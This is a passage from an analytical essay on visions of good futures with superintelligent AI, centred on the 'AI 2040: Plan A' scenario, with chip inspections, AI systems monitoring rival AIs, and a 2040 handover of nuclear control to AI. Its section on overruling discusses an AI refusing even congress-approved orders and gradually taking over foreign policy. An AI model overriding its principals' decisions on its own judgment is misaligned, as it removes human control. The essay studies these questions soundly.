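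At first, all training of new models stops, but people keep using the old ones. Neither government trusts the other, so each needs to know where the other's chips are. New chips are fairly easy to track because only a few factories make them. Most existing chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and inspectors can find many of the rest through sales records. "AI 2040: Plan A" estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of all chips. If China had a million, it could hide about 15,000. By the paper's calculations, a secret project with so few chips would need more than ten years to produce a decisive advantage.

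The chips they find go to licensed data centres, where each country installs monitoring equipment and sends inspectors to the other. This equipment does not exist yet, and Alexander says it would take one or two years to get ready. Kokotajlo expects the first equipment to cost less than $10 billion.

Companies must also publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters. Customers' conversations and the finished models stay private. If the models were released, a secret project could use a copy to catch up, and terrorists could strip out its safeguards. The openness is partly meant to protect ordinary people. If a company trained its chatbot to nudge voters towards one party, outsiders could find out, and dozens of other companies would offer a comparable product. Kokotajlo likens this openness to the list of ingredients on food.

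Because factories keep making chips throughout the deal, a race that restarted in 2036 would be much faster than the one that stopped in 2029. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls this its "dry tinder" problem. The plan's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country makes its new data centres easy for the other to destroy. America builds its data centres in Mongolia, and China builds its data centres in Canada. If the deal collapses, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese data centres, but China destroys the data centres first. In Mongolia, America likewise destroys its data centres before China can seize them. Larsen accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if this threat is reliable, inspections work, and moving quickly has large benefits. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the argument fails if any one of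 these is false.

### Why the plan does not simply stop

One alternative to carefully resuming research is a long halt, which might look safer. "AI 2040: Plan A" calls this Plan S and is fairly sympathetic to it, but its main objection is that treaties don't last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. Better chips and algorithms would also gradually make inspections ineffective, just as they would weaken Aguirre's cap on computation.

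In the early 2030s, companies start training stronger models again, under a ceiling that both governments raise together. By the middle of the decade, AI is about as able as the best human experts, and the governments hold it there while huge numbers of AIs work on alignment. To keep these AIs in check, companies house them in guarded data centres and have AIs from rival companies and countries watch them.

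The plan's ceiling on AI capabilities has to hold under great pressure. A reader of Mowshowitz's introduction to the plan objected that with millions of expert AIs at work, somebody would produce superintelligence within a few years. This is a serious worry because "AI 2040: Plan A" estimates that without the deal, going from AI that beats top experts to superintelligence would take only two months. Under the plan, the world stays at the expert-beating level for about five years. "AI 2040: Plan A" argues that nobody could secretly do the necessary research at a sufficient scale, so the plan again depends on the inspectors.

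Friedman reports the authors' estimate that the deal has about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6% a year if the risk is constant. This supports their preference for moving on, but it undermines the reassurance, as 80,000 Hours describes it, that the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. At that rate, a deal made in 2029 would have only about a 13% chance of still being intact in 2060.

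### Growth, jobs and the dividend

Even during the plan's "slowdown", the economy would grow faster than ever before. In the scenario, growth is about 85% in 2032–33, and governments then limit it to one doubling a year through a cap-and-trade system for the right to use computing power. They want the limit because small differences in growth rates between countries compound quickly. Alexander gives the example that if America grew at 150% a year and China at 100%, after ten years America would have grown about nine times as much as China and could crush it. The limit is a much more specific answer to the *stability* test than the company essays offer.

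It is unclear whether an economy can double in a year, since at 3% growth doubling takes about 23 years. Individual industries have grown that fast. American factories built about 6,000 aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, an average of one doubling a year. But they did it by taking workers and metal from other industries, and the economy as a whole less than doubled over the same period. *AI 2040: Plan A* predicts that robots will build more robots, so that labour stops being scarce. That could work, though the robots would still need copper, electricity and land. *A short summary*, which is otherwise very favourable to the plan, says its robot forecasts are not explained in enough detail.

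ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese account of the scenario, says AI does about 85% of all labour by 2035. A year or two later, only 8% of Americans have jobs. Most people live on a "citizen's dividend", which the American government funds with revenue from AI and robots. Astral Codex Ten puts the dividend at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for steeply falling prices. ITmedia puts the 2035 payment at around $1 million.

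Alexander's two figures are hard to reconcile with the limit on growth. The dividend rises 64-fold in two years, but an economy that doubles once a year grows only fourfold in that time. Either the payments grow from a tiny share of the economy to a very large one, or the adjustment for prices accounts for much of the rise. The government ties the dividend to the production of computing power, which might grow faster than the rest of the economy. In a footnote, the scenario has world GDP growing roughly 200-fold in the 2030s and average wealth rising about as much, but it is hard to tell from an average how a farmer in Malawi would fare.

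The social side is less detailed. Kokotajlo expects political factions to break up and re-form around new issues, and new ideologies to replace old ones, many based on ideas that AI discovered. He thinks people would find the period "bewildering and scary", but that it could turn out well with good policies. He adds that society would change more slowly than technology because people would still think at their usual speed. This doesn't answer the *purpose* test. *AI 2040* explains in detail how an unemployed accountant gets paid in 2036 but says very little about what she does all day. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, says the real world will probably be stranger and harder for humans to understand than the scenario.

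### Who can overrule whom after 2040

Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, they hand part of the government over to them. In Alexander's account, AI takes the sovereignty layer, which includes final control of nuclear weapons, while humans keep the policy layer, which covers day-to-day decisions. The handover is meant to remove dangers that come from people, such as war and the collapse of the deal. It is much narrower than the God version that Alexander defends elsewhere.

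In the easiest case, a president attempts a coup and orders a nuclear launch for no reason, and the AI that controls the missiles refuses. The president's only effect on the outcome is to give the order that the AI refuses, and hardly anyone would object. Human officials have tried to provide the same safeguard. In Richard Nixon's last days in office, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him or the secretary of state before acting on any unusual order from the president. An AI would be more dependable than a worried official, but Nixon had the power to fire Schlesinger.

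Suppose instead that a hostile country seizes an ally's island in 2041. Congress approves a conventional missile strike on the airfields the invaders are using, and the president orders it. The AI predicts a 2% chance that the strike will lead to nuclear war. If the AI allows the strike, humans have made the decision and could have decided otherwise. But 20 such strikes would together carry a 33% chance of nuclear war, which the handover was supposed to prevent. An AI with the job of preventing nuclear war therefore has a reason to refuse this order, and probably to refuse the troop movements and arms sales that would lead to the next one, so it would gradually come to make foreign policy.

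People could write a limit into the handover, for example that the AI may refuse an order only if the risk of nuclear war is above 5%. That would be a real human decision with lasting effects, but the AI would still estimate the risk, and nobody could check the estimate except with another AI. The German jurist Carl Schmitt wrote in 1922 that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception. By that standard, we need to know who decides which layer a new question belongs to, as well as which layer contains the missiles. If the AI decides, humans keep the policy layer only as far as the AI agrees.

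An ordinary budget leaves people much more to decide. Long before 2040, voters and politicians in the scenario rely on AI forecasters, whose predictions help break political deadlocks. If these forecasters drafted three budgets for Congress and one was better for everybody, the vote would be a formality. But usually one draft would do more for pensioners in Ohio and another for children in Texas, and no forecast can settle which matters more. A different Congress would pass a different budget, so the vote meets the definition of meaningful agency.

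The forecasters have still reduced millions of possible budgets to three. Open research helps because a senator who suspects bias can examine how a company trained its forecaster, or ask a competitor for a fourth budget. Neither step helps if all the forecasters share the same mistake, and neither protects the senator from an honest forecaster that is very persuasive. "AI 2040: Plan A" calls for persuasive forecasters because it relies on them to win support for good policies.

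The dividend presumably belongs to the policy layer too, so Congress could cut it while more than nine in ten Americans live on it. Kokotajlo warns that governments have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". But the sovereignty layer may protect people, because voters who can't go on strike can still vote the government out, and an AI that prevents coups would stop the government from cancelling the election. This protection could replace some of the leverage that workers lose, which is perhaps the best argument for separating the two layers.

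In China, the same arrangement would protect a leader whom citizens cannot vote out. Alexander writes that the paramount leader would keep control of daily decisions, just as the American president would. An AI that blocks coups might also block an uprising like the one that ended communist rule in Romania in December 1989, when the army changed sides. It might equally refuse to fire on the protesters. The outcome depends on what the AI counts as a coup, and each country would choose its own AI's values or leave the choice to companies and individuals. The AIs would settle conflicts between these values by bargaining that humans could not follow.

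### Dividing up the stars

The AIs begin to build superintelligence soon after the handover. Alexander says they start so early just to keep the story moving, and that if the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them the time. The superintelligences then help to plan humanity's future in space "in consultation with human governments". "AI 2040: Plan A" describes this only in an epilogue and a supplement, both classed as speculative. Alexander says the writers worried that Washington readers would find auctions of galaxies too strange.

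*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that these auctions would make today's distribution of wealth permanent. Rich people could buy up other people's galaxies, and everyone else would become an underclass, though a wealthy one by 2026 standards. The bidding could be lopsided, since someone worth $100 billion has as much money as 62,500 people receive from the dividend in a year, even at the 2035 rate. Property in space could last for billions of years, and the people who lost the auction would never get another chance to bid. The objector still places the plan among the best 5% of outcomes that could realistically happen.

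Owners would also have to keep their promises across enormous distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* points out that if one distant owner cheats another, the news might take millions of years to reach everyone who trades with the cheat. It builds on a suggestion in the *AI 2040* supplement to set conditions for every probe that leaves to settle another system, and considers putting a superintelligent guard on board. The guards would need to know what to forbid. A reader of the *AI 2040* announcement on the Alignment Forum liked the authors' admission that torture and slavery are hard to define, and that it may take a superintelligence to work out the exact boundaries. If so, AI would write part of the law as well as enforce it.

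### A wise president by assumption

The most common complaint about Plan A concerns politics. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put greed and personal interest aside. Friedman argues more pointedly that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't just assume the political change the policy depends on.

The authors reply that they assume wisdom only of America, while other countries act in their own interests and try to cheat. They also ask critics to compare Plan A with other existing plans, not with a fantasy in which nobody faces a hard choice. When Semafor asked Kokotajlo whether a more hopeful message would sell better, he said the goal had been careful analysis and that others could make it inspiring.

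*AI 2040* assumes that the United States carries out the plan fully and on time. Friedman is right that a scenario built on this assumption cannot show that the plan is feasible. The scenario is still useful because it can reveal problems the plan would have even if it were followed, such as the growing stock of chips.

One reader of the announcement on the AI Futures Project's blog described how the politics could go wrong. If voters were frightened enough to support the deal, candidates would compete to sound tough, and the simplest promise would be to take over the AI companies. The reader cited America's past ban on alcohol as evidence that the country is capable of drastic measures. A takeover would give the president direct control of the leading AIs, and the plan's attempt to spread power among dozens of companies would fail at the start.

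"AI 2040: Plan A" also predicts strong opposition from the leading companies. This now looks a little too pessimistic, since Amodei publicly supported agreed limits two months after the scenario appeared. But he has not proposed publishing all of Anthropic's research, which would give every competitor the methods the company spends billions of dollars to develop.

### Everyone outside the two capitals

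Most people live outside America and China. In Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten, other countries join as observers who do not quite have a vote. They follow the rules and in return get data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Alexander calls this a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, so a Nigerian's income would depend on the generosity of two foreign governments. According to a comment on *Job less utopia macroeconomics in the age of AGI*, the scenario gives people outside America a smaller dividend only because that seemed more plausible to its authors.

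*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether the arrangement would achieve what its authors want. One of them replies that they debated how much structure to impose and decided on open research and the threat to data centres, leaving countries to "muddle through" everything else. He invites critics to propose something better. Kokotajlo adds that there would be no global regulator, because each country would regulate its own companies while the others watched.

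In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, he compares the daily contact between the two governments to the cooperation between America and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. America and the Soviet Union had been hostile and kept spying on each other, but their staffs still planned the war together. The comparison is a good reason to think rivals can cooperate, but it is less comforting for third countries, because at Yalta in 1945 the wartime allies settled Poland's eastern border without any Poles present.

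### Why other visions start later

*AI 2040* helps explain why most hopeful writers skip the transition. Banks could begin with kind Minds and Bostrom with a solved world, but anyone who starts in 2026 has to explain why each government and company would agree. The result is less attractive than an ideal society. A writer free to design the end state would probably pay everyone the same dividend and would not leave a one-party government in place for an AI to guard.

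These compromises also have lasting effects. The countries that sign the deal in 2029 shape the AIs that control the weapons in 2040, and people who are rich before the transition can buy galaxies after it. A vision that begins once everything is settled therefore leaves out how people got there, which partly determines what they can decide afterwards.

The other hazard is that the scenario had to give dates, and they already look late. It assumes that without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. In July, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, and the group's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 leaves even less time. On that forecast, the 2029 deal would come after AI had surpassed the people who build it, and governments would need to start developing the inspection equipment now.

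Kokotajlo has since changed his mind and now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, partly because much Chinese progress builds on American progress. That would save the time it takes to negotiate a treaty, but it would require the president to slow down before China has agreed to anything, which even the scenario's wise president was unwilling to do.

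## Are good futures only badly described?

Every vision so far has had trouble with at least one of the six tests. Perhaps good futures with superintelligent AI are possible, and people may just describe them badly, struggle to imagine them or judge them unfairly. Readers found imaginary good societies unappealing long before any of them included a superintelligence.

### Happiness by contrast

In "Can Socialists Be Happy?", published in the left-wing weekly *Tribune*, George Orwell, writing as John Freeman (1943), argues that descriptions of permanent happiness have all failed. The Cratchits seem truly happy at their Christmas dinner in *A Christmas Carol*, he says, because for once they have enough to eat and because the dinner comes only once a year. H. G. Wells imagined worlds without war, dirt, disease or overwork. Everybody wants to be rid of those things, but Orwell doubts that anyone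 wants to live in Wells's worlds. He thinks Jonathan Swift attacked human folly brilliantly in *Gulliver's Travels*, but finds the wise horses Swift admired dreary and says they seem rather glad to die. Preachers, he adds, can terrify a congregation with hell but fall back on words like "bliss" to describe heaven.

Orwell suspects that people cannot describe happiness, or perhaps even imagine it, except as relief. He compares the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache. They try to make permanent something that was valuable because it was temporary.

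This fits the company essays well. Amodei's chapters on disease are moving because they describe relief, while his pages on life afterwards lack detail. That doesn't mean life afterwards would be bad, since people can highly value things they rarely think about, such as healthy teeth.

Orwell's solution was to change the goal. He thought socialists really wanted human brotherhood, with happiness as a possible by-product, and that trying to foresee in detail what came next only confused matters. He also wanted a world in which charity was unnecessary. That is harder to combine with AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, because if a vision gives no reason for the payments to continue, it leaves people dependent on charity.

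### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Orwell complains mostly that utopias are dull. Holden Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021), agrees and adds that they sound homogeneous and alien.

Descriptions of good futures sound dull because people get much of their satisfaction, and many of their friendships, from struggle. Even jokes are usually at someone's expense. The descriptions sound homogeneous because a writer who describes a typical day has to pick one, and few readers will want that day. If everyone in the book lives that way, readers start to wonder who is making them. They sound alien because people value many things about their lives that they couldn't list, so an invented world always seems to have something missing.

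Karnofsky's example is B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* (1948), about a community where people work four hours a day and spend the rest on music, chess and tennis. Almost every sentence in a summary of the novel seems to describe an improvement on ordinary life, but Karnofsky pictures fake smiles and people playing tennis half-heartedly while wondering what it is all for. He then learns that the community has a taboo on saying thank you. A writer can avoid these problems, as Nozick does, by promising only freedom and not describing daily life, but then readers have nothing to picture.

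Karnofsky also gathered the most appealing descriptions of utopia he could find, wrote some himself, and had several hundred people rate them in a survey run through Positly, an online recruitment service. None averaged as high as 4 on a five-point scale. The highest-rated one described a world built around freedom, where people could live as they liked unless they got in somebody else's way. They could buy and sell anything, and choose their own activities and their children's education. Technology and wealth would let everyone afford whatever they wanted, and everyone would feel happy and fulfilled and have strong friendships.

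A version that kept the freedom but left out the wealth and happiness came third, while the others in the top five all stressed abundance. Karnofsky had not expected freedom to win, because most respondents were on the political left. The utopia he wrote that centered on government did terribly.

Single features scored much higher than whole worlds. Karnofsky's *Visualizing Utopia* reports that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" each scored at least 4.5. Orwell noticed that people respond to Wells's utopias in the same way, wanting every feature but not wanting to live there.

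The survey doesn't show why. An average of 3.5 could mean everybody was lukewarm, as we would expect if utopias are dull, or that half the respondents gave a 5 and half gave a 2, as we would expect if each description suits only some people. Some may also have marked a world down because they didn't believe in it. *What if AI development goes well?*, a forum post defending the study of ideal institutions for AI, takes the result as evidence that people dislike utopias that don't respect their differences. The third-placed description supports this a little, although people may like freedom partly because they assume they could afford to use it.

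The winning description also stipulates that everyone can afford everything and feels fulfilled, so the respondents were rating a world that had already passed the *livelihood* and *purpose* tests. Nobody asked them whether they would still like it if people's freedom lasted only as long as an AI allowed.

Karnofsky later tried to write something better. He suggests a range of worlds, from today's world without cancer to one where everybody feels constant pleasure, and expects most readers would be satisfied with one in between. In one of the middle worlds, nobody has to work for food or medical care, and people spend their time on art, games and science far more ambitious than ours. One artwork lets you live through fifty years of somebody's life, including a marriage that slowly fails, so that you can hear one song at exactly the right moment afterwards. People still compete, envy each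 other and make fun of each other's taste. Some of them manage the artists' money or do repairs, and artists who can't find anyone to help have to do those jobs themselves.

I find this world more attractive than most of the others, but much of its appeal comes from work that cognitive dominance would take away. If AI does everything better and more cheaply, no artist needs a human bookkeeper, and scientists discover things that AI has already found. Karnofsky says he assumes whatever wealth, technology and policy his worlds require. He also assumes, without saying so, that AI leaves people something useful to do.

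He quotes a less flattering explanation in *Utopia links*. According to a post on Overcoming Bias, people's loyalty to ideal worlds is "paper thin" because they really want conflicts they can win. If that is true, no writer could satisfy everyone, since somebody has to lose.

### A prize for imagining 2045

If the problem is a lack of imagination, a prize might help. In 2022 Aguirre's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, offered up to $100,000 for hopeful futures with AI. According to the institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams entered, with 352 people from 44 countries. Entrants had to describe 2045 in a world where AGI had existed for at least five years. The institute counts an AI as AGI if it is more capable than a human at all tasks, which covers most of the definition of cognitive dominance but not the price.

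Each team submitted a timeline with two events and a statistic for every year from 2022, two stories about a day in somebody's life, short answers to a list of questions, and a picture, video, piece of music or other artwork. *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* includes questions about how AGI had stayed safe and how power over AI was distributed. The organisers chose twenty finalists and invited public comment on them before announcing the winners.

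The rules made the task easier by letting entrants assume that America, the European Union and China had kept an uneasy balance of power and that there had been no major war. Entrants therefore didn't have to pass the *stability* test, at least between great powers.

Mako Yass, a designer and programmer in Auckland, entered the contest after seeing people call the brief impossible, and won first place with "To Light". In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *What if AI-enabled life extension allowed some people to live forever?*, Yass describes an AI-designed medicine that cures most diseases and is delivered free by drones shaped like doves. In this future, researchers read an AI's predictions directly from its internal workings before releasing it. If they find that it predicts human extinction within fifty years, the alarm helps bring about a worldwide alliance to build a safe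 AI. Every human gets an equal share of humanity's future resources and the best possible financial advice.

The AI in "To Light" does surpass people at everything, and people decide whether to take the medicine and whether to have their minds transferred into a stronger form. It is less clear who makes larger decisions. Yass hopes that we could tell the AI to work out what humans and animals want and then do it. A theory of bargaining would have to settle conflicts between their wishes, and Yass says that theory still needs a lot of work. On this account, a properly aligned AI "hands the control right back". In the end the AI merges into what humanity has become, so the story shows little about how people like us would keep a say alongside a separate, superior AI.

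The entries that won second prizes went in opposite directions. Seven academics wrote "Core Central", and CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) describes them as a joint team from two Cambridge research centres. Wagner, a rival entrant, compares the entry to a UN report in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. Its tone is sober, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *What if global challenges led to more centralization?*, a single central AGI system becomes the model of government for the whole world, which eventually moves beyond nation states. AI may well be dominant in that world, but it also does much of the governing.

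Wagner's own entry, "Peace Through Prophecy", keeps people in charge. Governments make wiser decisions using AI research tools and prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen. They then agree on a plan for building superintelligence safely. Humans therefore make most of their decisions before AI is better at making them. One of the entry's creators told the Future of Life Institute that the ideas were exciting but untried.

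In "Hall of Mirrors", which won a third prize, AGI has little practical effect, while narrower AI transforms medicine, therapy and the media. People live in separate media bubbles that support them, but they can't agree on what is true. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, the story's author calls its fast but safe AGI "extremely contrived". *FLI podcast series Imagine a World* describes another world from the contest, where the best AGIs are so large and expensive that people consult them only in special settings, like oracles. That removes the "more cheaply" half of the premise, so humans would still have a reason to do most of the thinking.

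So none of these worlds clearly shows unenhanced humans keeping a real say once AI does every cognitive task better and more cheaply. This is only modest evidence that such a world can't be described. The organisers didn't ask for exactly that kind of world, they limited each answer to 250 words, and the winners wrote before ChatGPT existed. But the entrants had plenty of imagination. Yass invented a symbiotic medicine, colonies around the sun and a machine that prints out your deepest wishes, but didn't say how people would settle conflicts between their wishes.

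People have kept trying to describe good futures. *icely's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, lists dozens of essays on better worlds by one collective and more than 70 posts by the writer Max Harms.

### Predicting a better mind

Another excuse is that nobody can predict in detail what a more capable mind would do. If you could predict every move of a strong chess program, you could play as well as it does. In Scientific American's *Visions of a Better World*, one scientist answered a question about the best outcome for humanity by saying that people's goals will change and that we may not have words for the later ones.

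The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls one kind of vision a "concrete utopia". It describes life on a human scale, such as his friend's hope of sitting on a giant pile of pizza playing video games. Carlsmith worries that such visions are far too small. He quotes Bostrom's joke about apes deciding whether to evolve into humans and listing "a lot of bananas" among the advantages. The apes would have been right about the bananas, but they could not have thought to list music or mathematics.

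Sublime utopias avoid this mistake by stressing how far the future lies beyond our understanding, but they may leave readers nothing to care about. "Eternal union with God" is less likely to be wrong than a heaven full of hymns, but harder to look forward to. Carlsmith recommends starting from the best moments people have already had, such as falling in love, and imagining much further in the same direction. That gives readers some idea of why the future might be wonderful without claiming to know the details of daily life.

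This is a good defence of vagueness about experience, but a weaker one of vagueness about power. Carlsmith himself points out that a real utopia would be a physical place with limits, and would need its own ways of distributing resources and handling conflicts. Someone could leave the pleasures of 2100 undescribed and still specify who can change the law.

Unpredictability is also a strange thing for an optimist to rely on. You can't predict the chess program's moves, but you can predict that you will lose, because you know it is designed to win. In the same way, we can expect an AI to cure diseases by methods we can't foresee, provided we know that curing them is its goal. If we are unsure of its goals, we can't promise that it will leave any decisions to us either.

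### Seventy ways to be wrong

A detailed story will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. A contest timeline covering 23 years, with two events and one statistic per year, makes 69 claims. Even if each claim were independent and 95% likely, the chance of all of them coming true would be about 3%. Each added detail also gives a hostile reader something else to attack, so careful writers have a reason to stay vague.

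But a wrong detail ruins a vision only if the rest depends on it. The medicine in "To Light" could come as an injection, or ten years later, and the world would be much the same. If the AI didn't hand control back, however, the future would no longer be good. A fair critic should replace a doubtful detail with a more likely one and see whether people still end up safe, fed and able to decide things.

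Scrutinising a scenario depends on separating the details that are easy to replace from those that are not. Critics of *AI 2040* could say that nobody will build Chinese data centres in Canada, and the plan could be changed to use another country. The inspectors would be harder to replace. The plan's precision helped readers find that weak point, which a vaguer plan might have hidden.

### Explaining 2026 to a weaver

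Critics may also be holding the future to a standard that the present would fail. A description of 2026 might sound bleak to a weaver in Norwich in 1700. Machines do the weaving, and most people work for strangers and spend the day looking at lighted glass. Many churches are nearly empty, couples live together without marrying, and many old people die in homes run by paid staff. Several governments have bombs that could burn every large city in an afternoon.

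The weaver might well call this a nightmare, but would be judging it without knowing what it is like to live here. Roughly a third of English children died before adulthood then, compared with fewer than one in a hundred now. A weaver who had lost two daughters might accept empty churches in a world where far more children survive.

A reader of *What if AI development goes well?* makes the same point about someone from a thousand years ago, who would wonder how a country could keep order without a king chosen by God. Karnofsky thinks many things about the modern world would horrify a person from 300 years ago, but that someone who lived through those 300 years gradually might feel fine about it. He therefore trusts gradual improvement, with different people making different choices, far more than any design.

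This is a strong reply to anyone who rejects a future because it is strange, but a weaker one to the six tests, because the weaver could apply them to our world too. The weaver might ask who feeds a weaver when machines do the weaving. At first, too often, nobody did, but later there were other jobs, and eventually pensions and unemployment benefits. If the weaver asked who rules and whether people can get rid of them, we could answer that voters can, and that they did in July 2024. An alliance and those bombs stop the French from invading, though that answer is not wholly comforting. Our answers have faults, but they name people and institutions, and the weaver could check whether they work. Most of the visions don't yet include answers like these about their own worlds.

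People can get used to something without approving of it. Those who minded each change most are dead, and their great-grandchildren never knew anything else. Gradual change is reassuring if people can refuse or reverse a step. If they can't, they might lose their influence just as gradually and feel fine about that too.

### What a better writer could fix

Better descriptions could help most with the problem of purpose. Readers who imagine a life without necessary work tend to picture an empty one, but they may be leaving out a lot, such as the promises, traditions and bedtime stories that Bostrom describes. If Orwell is right about contrast, they would probably underrate such a life even if it were good. Bad description explains much of the problem but not all of it, since a surgeon may still miss being needed.

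Poor description also explains part of the problem with *disagreement*. A novel has to follow particular people, so it makes a varied society look uniform, and a reader who hates the hero's village may not notice that there are ten thousand others. But better writing would not stop two groups from wanting the same holy site. On *transition*, readers can fairly reject a plan that doesn't explain why anyone would take the first step, but they shouldn't reject one just because its dates turn out wrong.

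The problems with *role*, *livelihood* and *stability* remain even when a future is described well. Millions of Banks's readers can picture life on an orbital, but they can also see that the Minds make the important decisions. *AI 2040* gives more economic detail than any of the other visions, and the detail makes it easier to see how much depends on Congress leaving the dividend alone.

A gifted writer could make that life appealing by giving the unemployed accountant a garden, a choir and a difficult sister. But those details wouldn't explain why the accountant still receives the dividend in 2060, when a rival country that stopped paying its own citizens could spend the money on more AI. The writer would need an economic or political explanation for that.

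## Does competition remove human influence?

The accountant's dividend would be safer if the government needed something from her. Governments have always needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and companies have needed them as staff and customers. Perhaps people have had influence mainly because they were needed, and competition removes whatever is no longer needed. If so, the visions fail because of an obstacle that better writing can't overcome.

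### Losing influence without a revolt

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the most detailed case that competition could remove human influence. They argue that people keep institutions working for them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and also just by being indispensable. A king who starves his farmers soon runs out of food himself, even if the farmers can't vote. Kulveit and colleagues think we overlook this second kind of influence because nobody has ever lived without it.

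In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for over a century. People therefore do most of the work and choose most of what gets produced. You earn money because somebody wants your work, and farmers, shippers and baristas provide your coffee because they want that money. If AI does the work, the money goes elsewhere, and companies make what its new owners want. This change could also speed itself up, because few people will train for ten years for a job that may disappear in five, leaving employers with fewer skilled people to hire and more reason to use AI.

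Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people get richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Culture has a similar safeguard, because until now ideas have needed people to hold and spread them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have about three. If AI wrote and spread ideas, an idea that was terrible for people could outlast everyone it harmed. Kulveit and colleagues give an early, mostly harmless example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. After a few lines of prompting,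 some models from other companies took on the same character.

Governments depend on people too, and even a secret police force needs staff, who might refuse an order. South Korea and Taiwan educated their citizens while still dictatorships, partly because a modern economy needed skilled workers, and both later became democracies. A dictator whose economy ran on AI would have less reason to build schools.

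Using one of these systems to repair another can create new problems. If wages collapse and voters win a dividend, they have an income again, but they now depend on the government's payments, and it no longer depends on their taxes. If they ask it to protect them from AI propaganda, they also give it more control over what they hear about the government. More referendums would give voters more power, but would also make the country easier to steer for anyone who can shape what voters believe. The companies that profit from AI can also spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

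The argument indicates the direction of change but doesn't estimate how quickly it would happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is fair, because mass unemployment could cause riots or leave companies without customers long before AI could do everything. Such a crisis would be painful, but it would give people a chance to change course while they were still needed.

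### Oil states and the intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil in *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series from 2025. A government funded by oil can neglect its people's schools and health without losing much income. Equatorial Guinea became one of Africa's richest countries per head after companies found oil there in the 1990s, but most of its people stayed poor, and the same president has ruled since 1979. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to have even less reason to invest in people, because an oil state still needs some people to run it.

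The economist Paul Krugman traces the term "resource curse" to Richard Auty in 1993 and calls the idea controversial. Part of the controversy is about growth. Frankel argues in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse?* (2026) that experience in America, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support the assumption that oil and gas production must crowd out manufacturing. This hardly affects Drago and Laine's argument, which is about whether rulers look after people they don't need.

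Norway is a more serious exception. All adults had the vote by 1913, decades before the country found a major offshore oil field in 1969, and it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. Eltaher, in *The Resource Curse*, credits the strong institutions Norway had before the oil. This is encouraging for existing democracies, and it supports Drago and Laine's advice to make institutions more democratic as AI grows more powerful. But most Norwegian adults still have jobs and pay income tax. Norway shows that good institutions can survive a windfall when the state also needs its people, but cognitive dominance would be a harder test.

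Qatar is closer to that test, because foreigners do most of the work. Its citizens, roughly a tenth of the population, get free schooling, free health care and well-paid government jobs. In 2021 they elected most of an advisory council for the first time, and in 2024 they voted in a referendum to abolish those elections. So rulers may treat citizens generously without needing their labour, but the citizens have little say in how they are governed.

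The comparison with oil is also imperfect because an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of its rivals, while oil keeps its value in the ground. Competition could pass much of the benefit of AI to customers through lower prices, but only to those with money to spend.

### What rivalry does to citizens

Oil states can neglect their people without any rival forcing them to. In "Anarchy as Architect" (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that competition between states can also force such neglect. States that organise themselves effectively defeat or outgrow the others, so "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". A technology that looks purely beneficial can therefore make people worse off if it gives harsh, unequal states an advantage over kinder ones.

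MacInnes presented related work with Dafoe at Duvenaud's July 2025 workshop. In *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, Schaeffer (2025) recorded the talk's premises that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes, so competition selects among institutions. Schaeffer could not tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes" or clearly wrong. The premises are close to platitudes, but they don't establish how often the institutions that help a society compete are also good for the people living under them.

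Military competition has led some states to free their people and others to harm them. After Napoleon crushed its army in 1806, Prussia began to abolish serfdom, partly in the hope that free peasants would fight harder. In 1931 Stalin said that the Soviet Union had ten years to catch up with its enemies or they would crush it. His government took grain from the peasants to feed the cities and pay for industry, and millions starved. A state with robot soldiers and AI engineers would not need willing soldiers, as Prussia did, so it would have no military reason to free anybody.

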